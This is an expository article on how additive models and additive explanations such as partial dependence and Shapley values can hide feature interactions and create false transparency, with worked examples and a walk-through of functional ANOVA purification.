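# Hidden interactions in models that look additive, and the risk of false transparency

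## What an additive model is and what its explanation claims

An additive model is a statistical model that makes a prediction by adding up separate contributions, one for each input variable, or feature. A model of house prices, for example, might add a constant, an amount that depends only on floor area, and an amount that depends only on the building's age. Statisticians have worked with such models since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers later took them up as an alternative to "black boxes", models such as large neural networks whose workings nobody can read off directly. Several popular methods for explaining black boxes also use the additive form, presenting a complicated model's prediction as a sum of shares, one per feature.

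The additive form is limited because features often matter jointly. Two drugs may each be fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination, so neither has a fixed contribution that a sum could include. The joint part of a model's behaviour is called an interaction. A sum of separate contributions can omit interactions, or spread them over the features without showing that they exist, even when its arithmetic is exact.

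### One curve per feature

For p features, an additive model has the form

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where f₀ is a constant and each fⱼ is a function of one feature only, known as its shape function. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, gave the family its present name, usually shortened to GAM. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient. Hastie and Tibshirani replaced those products with smooth curves of no prescribed form, estimated them from the data, and centred each one so that it averages zero. Without the centring, one could add 5 to one curve, subtract 5 from another, and have the same model with different pictures.

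The model is easy to read because each feature's curve stays the same whatever values the other features take. Moving feature j from a to a′ changes the output by fⱼ(a′) − fⱼ(a) for every case in the data. A set of p plots, one per feature, therefore shows the whole model.

When a GAM predicts a yes-or-no outcome, its curves usually add up to a score in log odds, which a further function converts into a probability. The curves' contributions are therefore additive in the score but not in the probability. For example, adding one point to the score raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%, or from 50% to about 73%.

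Researchers have since changed how they fit the curves but kept the additive form. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, builds each curve out of many small decision trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a separate neural network for each feature and add up the outputs. They say the resulting graphs describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, which is correct, since each network takes one number and returns one number. Their models nearly matched an unrestricted neural network at predicting deaths in intensive care (0.830 against 0.832 on their accuracy measure) but did worse on California house prices, with an error of 0.562 against 0.492.

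Shortfalls like the one on house prices are a reason to let some features act in pairs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a small number of two-feature terms to the sum and called the result a GA2M:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

A heat map can show each pairwise term. The fitting procedure first builds the best GAM, then ranks all possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the top few.

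How much the pairs matter depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, ran EBMs with and without them. On Bikeshare, a dataset of bicycle rentals, adding pairs to the single-feature curves cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4. On a dataset of diabetes indicators, adding pairs barely raised the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), from 0.829 to 0.831. With pairs included, additive models now compete with most alternatives on tabular data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report that theirs ranked in the top third of about thirty methods across 300 datasets. Koike objects that the pairwise plots these models learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known in the field.

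### The asthma curve

The best-known argument for reading curves comes from a project on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institutional project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the project decided against using them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another system in the project, which was less accurate but built from readable rules, had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

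The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide on admissions would have turned away people who had done well because hospitals admitted them. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The project's researchers knew how to repair that fault, but they could not tell what other similar faults the networks contained, so they used logistic regression instead.

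Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, with an AUC of 0.8576 against 0.8460 for random forests and 0.8432 for logistic regression. Its asthma term wrongly lowered the risk score, as the old rule had, but this time the error was visible on a graph. An expert could delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score, without changing the other terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the score, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. A later AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports the belief that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned the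 chest pain pattern without anyone knowing.

### Interactions and the four-point difference

The pneumonia model includes ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, one of which is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A single curve for age cannot show both patterns.

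The part of a feature's effect that one can write as a function of that feature alone is its main effect. An interaction is whatever no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. For two features there is a test that needs only subtraction. Take two values of the first feature, a and a′, and two of the second, b and b′, and compute

Δ = f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

The first two terms give the effect of moving from b′ to b when the first feature is at a. The last two subtract the effect of the same move when the first feature is at a′. In an additive function of two features everything cancels: each curve value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the constant enters twice with each sign. So Δ is zero for every choice of the four values. The converse holds as well. If Δ is always zero, fix a′ and b′ and rearrange:

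f(a, b) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′)

The right-hand side is a function of a, plus a function of b, minus a constant, which makes f additive.

Consider an invented model that scores a patient's risk of bleeding from two drugs:

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 10 | 13 |
| With drug A | 14 | 25 |

Here Δ = 25 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 8. Drug A adds 4 points for a patient who does not take B and 12 for a patient who does. If the last cell were 17, Δ would be zero and drug A would add 4 points for everyone.

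*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) builds an interaction detector on this difference. One of its examples is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which adds two inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation that neural networks perform many times. If each input takes the values 1 and −1, the difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the inputs interact. If each takes the values 1 and 0, the difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which shows only that the function is additive across those four points.

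With more than two features, one tests a pair for interaction by varying it and holding the other features fixed, and the result may depend on the values chosen for them. Interactions can also involve three or more features. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) define the three-way case similarly: three features interact jointly when the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the three. An example is the product x₁x₂x₃, which a GA2M has no term for.

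### Additive explanations of models that are not additive

In a GAM, the curves are the model. When somebody instead trains a neural network or a large collection of decision trees and then uses a separate method to explain its predictions, the result is a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods produce a sum even though the model is not one. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, describe several of them in a common notation. The bleeding table is small enough to apply them by hand, assuming each of its four cells has the same number of patients.

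Partial dependence is the average prediction when one feature is set to a chosen value z and the others keep their observed values:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, other features of case i)

For drug A, this gives (14 + 25)/2 = 19.5 with the drug and (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 without it, a gap of 8 points.

Shapley values, which software users mostly know as SHAP, are a form of feature attribution: they give each feature a number as its share in one prediction. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S take this patient's values and the rest vary as in the data. Then

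φⱼ = the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders in which one can add the features

where S holds the features that come before j in the order. For a patient on both drugs, the average prediction over all patients is 15.5. Adding drug A first raises it by 4, to 19.5. Adding it after drug B raises it by 6, from 19 to 25. The Shapley value of drug A is therefore 5, that of drug B is 4.5 by the same reckoning, and 15.5 + 5 + 4.5 = 25, the model's output. For a patient on drug A alone, the Shapley value of drug A is 3. Tan and colleagues point out what follows from such cases: the values sum to the prediction at every point, yet they do not make up an additive model, because the number for one feature changes with the others.

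LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood of one input, and reports the coefficients. That linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates another and stands in as its explanation. A surrogate can also cover all the data at once. Tan and colleagues train additive surrogates by choosing the curves h that minimise the average squared gap between the two models:

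(1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − h₀ − Σⱼ hⱼ(xᵢⱼ)]²

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its scores match the model's on a stated set of inputs. The best additive surrogate for the bleeding table gives scores of 8, 15, 16 and 23 where the model gives 10, 13, 14 and 25, so it is off by 2 points in every cell.

### Three claims in one sum

Writers often make strong claims about additive models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the EBM "completely interpretable" and its explanations of single predictions exact. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue for restraint, because the additive form can serve as a "seal of interpretability" on models whose curves remain hard to interpret. A reader may take an additive explanation to claim that the parts sum to the output, that each part has a stable meaning, and that the parts predict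 what happens when the inputs change. Separating these three claims makes both positions easier to assess.

Whether an explanation's parts sum to the model's output can be checked by arithmetic. A GAM's terms sum to its score by construction. Shapley values, added to a baseline, sum to the output at every input for any model. Partial dependence curves, once centred and added to the average prediction, reproduce the output only if the model is additive.

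For a part of the model to have a stable meaning, the same feature value should make the same contribution wherever it occurs, and the part's label should describe what the part measures. A GAM meets the first requirement, and a GA2M does too if the reader looks at the pairwise terms along with the curves. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that a GAM is interpretable only if its features are. A curve's meaning also depends on the other features in the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining will change some of the remaining curves, because the features are correlated; and more than one set of curves can sometimes produce nearly the same predictions.

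Most people want an explanation to predict the effect of a change, because they intend to act on it. In a GAM, a feature's curve shows exactly how the model's output changes when that feature changes. Shapley values don't guarantee this. The patient on both drugs has a Shapley value of 5 for drug A, but removing drug A lowers the model's score by 12, from 25 to 13. The 5 is correct, but it is drug A's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one, which need not equal the effect of stopping the drug.

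False transparency is confidence in one's understanding of a model that looks justified but rests on an explanation that omits what drives the model's behaviour. A doctor who checks that 15.5, 5 and 4.5 add up to 25, and concludes that stopping drug A would lower the score by 5 points, has this false confidence. The explanation omits the interaction between the drugs. Misreading the asthma curve is a different mistake. Switching on the asthma input lowers the pneumonia model's score by exactly the amount on the graph, so a reader who expects that has understood the model. The mistake would be to conclude that asthma also lowers patients' risk, when patients with asthma are at higher risk without the intensive care that produced the pattern.

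## How per-feature summaries average interactions away

In the bleeding example, drug A has a Shapley value of 5 for a patient whose score would fall by 12 without it. The numbers differ because a Shapley value averages over the other features to summarize a feature's effect as a single number. Partial dependence also averages over the other features, but produces a curve. In both cases, averaging can shrink an interaction or remove it from the summary. The loss is easiest to calculate when the features are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the others.

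### What partial dependence keeps

One can split any function of three features into a constant, three single-feature terms, three pairwise terms and a three-way term:

f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃ + f₁₂₃

If the features are independent, exactly one such split has the property that every term averages zero over each of its own features. The partial dependence of x₁ holds x₁ fixed and averages over x₂ and x₃. The constant and f₁ survive this. Every other term contains x₂ or x₃ and averages to zero, including the interactions that involve x₁. So

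PD₁(x₁) = f₀ + f₁(x₁)

Liu and Hiabu (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that a partial dependence curve recovers a feature's main effect but contains no information about its interactions.

In the bleeding table, the constant is 15.5, drug A contributes plus or minus 4, and drug B plus or minus 3.5. The interaction adds 2 for patients on both drugs or neither, and subtracts 2 for patients on only one. Both partial dependence curves would be the same if the interaction were 200 instead of 2.

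When the features are independent, the main-effect curves plus the constant approximate the model with a smaller average squared error than any other additive function.

### A flat curve for a feature that matters

Liu and Hiabu give an example in which almost everything is interaction:

y = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃)

plus a little noise. The features are independent and normally distributed. Their means are 0, −1 and −1, and their standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 0.8. The factor 1 + x₃ therefore averages zero. Writing E for an average,

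PD₁(x₁) = x₁² · E[x₂] · E[1 + x₃] = x₁² · (−1) · 0 = 0

The curve for x₁ is flat at zero, yet x₁ matters a great deal. For any single case the output is c·x₁², where c = x₂(1 + x₃). This is a parabola that opens upwards if c is positive and downwards if c is negative. Moving x₁ from 0 to 2 changes the output by 4c, typically nearly 6 points up or down, but the upward and downward parabolas cancel in the average. Knowing x₂ and x₃ but not x₁ would explain only a third of the variance of the noise-free output.

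A careful analyst might go on to plot the features in pairs. The same arithmetic gives all six plots:

| Features plotted | Partial dependence |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 |
| x₃ | −(1 + x₃) |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | −x₁²(1 + x₃) |
| x₂ and x₃ | x₂(1 + x₃) |

The surface for x₁ and x₂ is as flat as their single-feature curves, so an analyst who chose that pair would conclude that neither feature has any effect. The surface for x₁ and x₃ reveals the effect of x₁, but the single-feature curves give no reason to check that pair. Together the three curves account for about a tenth of the variance.

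The curve is exactly flat only if 1 + x₃ happens to average zero, but partial masking doesn't require that coincidence. If the mean of x₃ were −0.5, the curve for x₁ would be −0.5x₁², so moving x₁ away from zero would appear to lower the output, even though it would raise the output in about 38% of cases.

Better fitting does not help either. Liu and Hiabu tuned an EBM, the boosted-tree method XGBoost, and a method of their own on this problem. They ran 20,000 rounds of tuning for each, then refitted the best version of each on 100,000 fresh points. All three models gave a nearly flat curve for x₁, which is the correct partial dependence.

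The effect is milder in real data. California house prices depend on latitude and longitude jointly, because closeness to the coast and the big cities matters. Liu and Hiabu found that the separate latitude and longitude curves of an EBM and of XGBoost showed largely steady trends. Averaging over one coordinate had smoothed out the local peaks in the other.

### Multiplying curves instead of adding them

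The proposed solution, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), builds the model from products of single-feature functions. If a model is one product, h₁(x₁)·h₂(x₂)·…·hₚ(xₚ), then averaging over the other features only multiplies hⱼ by a constant, so partial dependence recovers the shape of hⱼ.

The constant can still be zero, though, as it is for x₁ in the example. TSL therefore requires every factor to be positive and obtains negative values by subtraction:

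f(x) = Σ [λ₊ · Πⱼ g₊ⱼ(xⱼ) − λ₋ · Πⱼ g₋ⱼ(xⱼ)]

The sum runs over a few stages, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The factors are positive, so they cannot cancel when averaged. For each feature, Liu and Hiabu plot two curves per stage. The "backbone", √(g₊ⱼ·g₋ⱼ), shows how strongly the feature scales the stage, and the "tilt", half the logarithm of g₊ⱼ/g₋ⱼ, shows the direction in which it pushes the stage's output. In the masked example, the backbone for x₁ recovers the parabola and the tilt stays small.

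TSL predicts reasonably well. Across 27 regression datasets, TSL and the EBM were each the best interpretable model on 5, while an older product-based method was best on 13. On a social mobility dataset known to be multiplicative, TSL's typical error was 9.48, compared with 20.21 for the EBM. The EBM did slightly better on California housing.

A TSL model has drawbacks as an explanation. Liu and Hiabu name non-uniqueness as its main limitation, since different products can fit the same data about equally well and refitting may produce different curves. They also consider the EBM the stronger choice when a problem is largely additive. A TSL curve is harder to use than a GAM curve because the effect of moving along it depends on all the factors it multiplies. In their housing model, the first stage has peaks in longitude at Los Angeles and San Francisco and a peak in latitude at the Bay Area.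 It overprices inland places where a longitude peak and a latitude peak cross, some of them desert, and the second stage has to subtract the excess. Anyone who reads only the first stage will wrongly conclude that these places are expensive.

### How a Shapley value divides an interaction

Shapley values do include interactions, but they divide them among the features. In the split above, an interaction term averages zero until all of its features take the patient's values. The whole term therefore goes to whichever of its features comes last in the order. Each one comes last equally often, so each gets an equal share:

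φ₁ = f₁ + ½(f₁₂ + f₁₃) + ⅓f₁₂₃

For the patient on both drugs, drug A gets 4 + ½·2 = 5. For the patient on drug A alone, it gets 4 − ½·2 = 3. Listing the terms separately would avoid the mixing, but p features have 2ᵖ subsets, and each can have its own term. *Woodelf++* (2026) describes an algorithm that computes the terms for ensembles of decision trees, though a reader would still have to make sense of the list.

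A main effect and a share of an interaction can cancel when added together. Take f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average output is zero, the main effect of x₁ is x₁, x₂ has no main effect, and the interaction is −2x₁x₂. Splitting the interaction equally between the inputs gives φ₁ = x₁ − x₁x₂, which is zero whenever x₂ = 1, and φ₂ = −x₁x₂.

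| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ | Change in output if x₁ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +6 |

At (1, 1), x₁ gets an attribution of 0, although flipping it changes the output by 2. The attribution is 0 because it averages two effects that cancel: x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. The partial dependence curve is also misleading, because it rises by 2 as x₁ goes from −1 to 1, even though the same change lowers the output by 2 whenever x₂ is 1.

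The opposite error also occurs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two rules about whether x₁ and x₂ are high, each being high half the time. The first rule outputs 1 if either is high, and it is applied to a case where both are. The second outputs 1 only if both are high, and it is applied to a case where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. In both cases the main effect of x₁ is 0.25 and the interaction term is −0.25, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.125. Yet lowering x₁ alone would change neither output. Under the first rule, the high x₂ is enough to keep the output at 1, and under the second, the low x₂ already makes it 0. The Shapley value is the same in these two opposite situations, and in neither does it equal the effect of changing x₁, which is zero.

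Some researchers object to the equal split itself. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) examines a change in three measurements that moves a heart-disease model's prediction from no disease to disease. The three-way interaction is worth 0.0103, and an equal split gives cholesterol a third of it, +0.0034. A rule that follows the model's behaviour between the start and end points gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two measurements together more than the whole interaction. *Aumann-SHAP* calls the medical consequences of the equal split severe. That seems too strong for one pair of points and such small amounts, but the change of sign is a fair warning. Both sets of shares add up to the same total, so checking the sum can't show which one to use.

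### One passenger, four explanations

Interactions can also make additive methods contradict one another. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic, and it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down fixes the features at the boy's values one after another and records how much the average prediction changes at each step.

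| Method | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

Every feature has a positive number in one row and a negative number in another. The LIME row is the weakest evidence, because LIME reports relative importance rather than contributions that sum to the prediction. The two Break Down rows are stronger evidence, since they differ only in the order of the features. Second class lowers a male passenger's chance by 7 percentage points when class comes before age, but raises a small boy's chance by 48 points when class comes after age. Both numbers are correct, and SHAP averages over all such orders.

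Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, searches for pairs of features that interact. For each pair, it takes the average prediction with both features fixed, subtracts the averages with each fixed alone, and adds back the average with neither fixed. It then ranks pairs and single features together by the size of their effects and shows a strongly interacting pair as a single bar. For the boy, age and class together raise the chance by 53.5 points.

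To find out how common such cases are, they ran iBreakDown on 28 classification datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest and three boosted-tree models with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3, then explained 50 predictions per model, 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but their tables give 2,036 out of 5,600, or 36%. The share was 51% for random forests and, for boosted trees, 46% at depth 3, 33% at depth 2 and 15% at depth 1.

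The last figure is odd, because trees of depth 1 use one feature each, so their sum is an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these detections to correlations in the data. The output scale may also be a cause, because such a classifier is additive in log odds but its features interact when the output being explained is a probability. Either way, the count depends on the detection method as well as on the models. It supports the claim that interactions are common in individual predictions, but not that they affect most predictions.

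### Tests on models with known answers

When explanations disagree, we can only tell which is wrong if we know the right answer. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms in one or more features, and treated each term's value as its true contribution. They then ran five explanation methods on the formulas: partial dependence, LIME, SHAP, SHAPR (a variant of SHAP for dependent features), and MAPLE, which like LIME fits local linear models.

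If a formula contains a joint term in features 1 and 2, a per-feature explanation has no entry that matches it. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore added the explanation's values for the two features and compared the sum with the joint term. This scoring is lenient, since an explanation can pass without showing that the features interact. Even so, all five methods became less accurate as the formulas gained more features and more interactions, and as the interactions involved more features at once.

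SHAP did best throughout. Carmichael and Scheirer measured error as the angle between the true and reported contributions, where 0 is perfect. On additive models fitted to three real tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 and partial dependence's from 0.278 to 0.821. Part of SHAP's lead may come from the scoring, which adds the true average of each contribution to SHAP's centred values before comparing them. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They add that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than their test models did, so a method that does poorly on the test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks.

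*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small neural networks whose weights are set by hand so that each network does one simple thing. On a plain weighted sum, all seven methods had errors of 0.005 or less. In another network, a yes-or-no feature decides which weight a numerical feature gets. The error there rose to 0.128 for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, to 0.073 for a sampling-based estimate, and to between 0.09 and 0.10 for LIME.

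In a third network, one feature can cancel another's effect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient's normal temperature, which is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. On this network, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470, while the sampling estimate had an error of 0.055. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so much of KernelSHAP's error must come from the estimation rather than the equal split.

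These results depend on Lee and colleagues' definition of the true attribution, which switches inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. When features interact, this is one of several conventions for dividing up the interaction, and a method that divides it differently is scored as having an error. Three methods based on the network's gradients had no error on the hand-built interacting network, but had errors of around 0.1 on networks trained to do the same task.

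Oh tests whether equal attributions mean equal behaviour, which avoids having to decide which attribution is right. For each feature in a prediction, Oh compares its effect alone (its centred partial dependence) with its effect in context (how far the output moves when only that feature changes). Oh uses this comparison to put the feature into one of six classes. For example, the feature may act the same in both settings, or the other features may amplify it, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse it.

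Oh applied this to random forests on four real datasets: medical insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals. Among pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, between 45% and 57% fell into different classes. Oh counted only features with a noticeable effect and a stable label, 812 of 3,360 entries, and the labels depend on a threshold for what counts as noticeable. The finding therefore covers only the features a reader would look at. In a model of insurance charges, smoking has a large effect by itself, and its interaction with the other features changes sign at a body-mass index of 30, which a single score for smoking cannot show.

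### When an average is the right number

Partial dependence and Shapley values are still calculated correctly in these cases. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) presents partial dependence as a description of a model's average behaviour, and some decisions depend on that average. If a hospital wants to know how its mean bleeding score would differ between giving everybody drug A and giving it to nobody, the answer is the 8 points given by partial dependence. But a doctor should not use that figure for a single patient, because no individual patient's score would change by 8.

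Shapley values can be defended in a similar way, because they divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction by a stated rule. In the ±1 example, the value of zero for x₁ is correct because its contributions average to zero over the two orders.

This defence works only if the reader knows what was averaged, and the label "effect of x₁" on a plot doesn't provide that information. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls this problem "aggregation bias". The name is slightly misleading, because the curve is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. The bias arises when a reader treats the average as the effect in each case, or treats a flat curve as proof that the model ignores a feature.

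Guides for practitioners, such as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), now warn that partial dependence can mislead when interactions are strong. That guide recommends drawing a curve for each individual alongside the average, or separate plots for different values of a second feature. In Liu and Hiabu's example, the individual curves would reveal the interaction because they would be parabolas spread around a flat average. Separate plots for different values of x₃ would also reveal it, but separate plots for different values of x₂ would show only flat curves.

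## Why one model can have several additive readings

The heat maps of a GA2M can show interactions that averages hide, but an analyst can move part of an effect between a curve and a heat map without changing any prediction. Two analysts can therefore plot the same model correctly and disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the output, a problem that a plain GAM does not have.

### Moving an effect between terms

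Take any function g of x₁ alone. Add it to the curve for x₁ and subtract it from the pairwise term:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + g(x₁)] + f₂(x₂) + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − g(x₁)]

The right-hand side still has one curve per feature and one term for the pair. *SCAN* (2026) gives a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The main term for x₁ slopes upwards on the left and downwards on the right, where the pairwise term makes up the difference. Statisticians call the terms of such a model non-identifiable, because the outputs do not determine them. Zhang and colleagues point out that fitting the same model from different starting points can therefore produce different explanations.

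The bleeding scores (10 with neither drug, 14 with A, 13 with B, 25 with both) have at least three natural readings. Let A and B equal 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the rest. Counting up from patients on neither drug gives

score = 10 + 4A + 3B + 8AB

Counting down from patients on both gives

score = 25 − 12(1 − A) − 11(1 − B) + 8(1 − A)(1 − B)

Drug A adds 4 points in the first reading, 12 in the second, and 8 in the centred version, where its contribution goes from −4 to +4. The 4 is its effect in patients who do not take B, the 12 is its effect in patients who do, and the 8 is the average of the two. The four-point difference Δ is 8 in all three readings, because any function of a single feature cancels out of it. The choice of reading therefore changes the size of the main effects but not whether there is an interaction.

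Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that even the apparent type of interaction can depend on the reading. They compare the same two rules that Oh used, here called AND (1 only if both features are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). These look like different mechanisms. If all four combinations are equally common, AND averages 0.25 and OR averages 0.75. In both rules, moving a feature from 0 to 1 raises the average output by 0.5, so the main effects are the same. Subtracting the constant and the main effects leaves the interaction:

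| x₁ | x₂ | Sum of main effects | AND | Left over from AND | OR | Left over from OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Both remainders are multiples of a centred XOR, a function that is +1 when the features differ and −1 when they match. The multiple is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR. The two interactions therefore have the same size and pattern but opposite signs, although Lengerich and colleagues call them identical. Since AND equals x₁ + x₂ − OR, a model that computes AND can be shown either as an AND heat map with no main effects or as two main effects, each with coefficient 1, minus an OR heat map.

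The choice of additive reading can affect research conclusions as well as plots. Wright, Ziegler and König used data simulated from several formulas to test whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants, and their results looked discouraging. One formula, named "interaction only", was a bare product of two variants. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the formulas with pure interactions, treating each variant as 0 or 1. The bare product is then AND, and two-thirds of its variance comes from main effects. In the rewritten formulas, every interaction had the same strength, while the main effects differed by up to a factor of three. The same simulations then suggested that forests find interactions more easily when the features involved have strong main effects.

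With continuous features, a change of origin is enough to alter the reading. The usual regression model with a product term is

Y = a + bX₁ + cX₂ + dX₁X₂

For any numbers α and β, the same model is

Y = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)X₁ + (c + dα)X₂ + d(X₁ − α)(X₂ − β)

Let a = 0 and b = c = d = 1. With α = β = 0, the model is written as X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, and each feature has a coefficient of 1. With α = β = −1, both coefficients are 0 and the same model becomes (X₁ + 1)(X₂ + 1) − 1, which looks like pure interaction. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product term accounts for a third of the output's variance in the first form and all of it in the second.

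The coefficient b + dβ is the slope of X₁ when X₂ equals β, so shifting the origin of X₂ changes which cases the coefficient describes. If X₂ is a temperature, converting it from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero point and can reverse the sign of X₁'s coefficient.

### Functional ANOVA

Centring each term is not enough to choose among the readings. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and average zero. The term X₁(X₂ − β) averages zero over all cases, whatever β is. But at a fixed value of X₁ it averages −βX₁, so the pairwise term still contains a main effect of X₁.

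Functional ANOVA, the general form of the zero-average split used earlier for independent features, prevents this by requiring every slice of a term to average zero. Let w(a, b) be the share of cases in which the first feature equals a and the second equals b. The pairwise term must satisfy

Σ_b w(a, b) f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every a

Σ_a w(a, b) f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every b

and each single-feature curve must average zero over the cases. In a heat map, this means that every row and every column has a weighted average of zero. A three-way term has to average zero along each of its three features. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

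These conditions make an interaction uncorrelated with every function of just one of its features. Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain.

Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent features, and Stone and Hooker later extended it to dependent ones. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard guarantee that the decomposition is unique if the density of the data stays above some positive minimum and below some finite maximum throughout the box of possible inputs.

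### Purification on a small table

Lengerich and colleagues call their procedure for reaching this split purification. It works on any model whose terms are finite tables, such as a sum of decision trees. To purify the bleeding scores, assume equal numbers of patients in the four cells and start with the whole model in the interaction table, with nothing in the constant or the curves:

| | Without B | With B |
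|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10 | 13 |
| With A | 14 | 25 |

1. Average each row. The results are 11.5 without A and 19.5 with A. Subtract them from their rows and add them to the curve for A. The table now reads −1.5 and 1.5 in the top row, −5.5 and 5.5 in the bottom row.
2. Average each column. The results are −3.5 and 3.5. Subtract them from their columns and add them to the curve for B. The table now reads 2 and −2 in the top row, −2 and 2 in the bottom row.
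3. Check the rows again. They still average zero, so the interaction is pure.
4. Average the curve for A, which gives 15.5, and move that to the constant. The curve becomes −4 and 4.

Each step subtracts a number in one place and adds it in another, so the predictions never change. Starting from either of the other readings gives the same result. In a model with higher-order interactions, one purifies the highest-order terms first and moves their averages into the lower-order terms.

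With equal weights, one pass is enough. When the features are correlated, removing the column averages disturbs the row averages, so the procedure has to repeat. In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, the first pass made almost all of the necessary adjustment. They also offer a proof that the remainder at least halves with each step, but that bound fails under strong correlation. Suppose 95% of patients are split equally between taking both drugs and taking neither, and the other 5% are split equally between A alone and B alone. The procedure still converges, but the remainder in the bleeding table shrinks by only 19% with each round of rows and columns.

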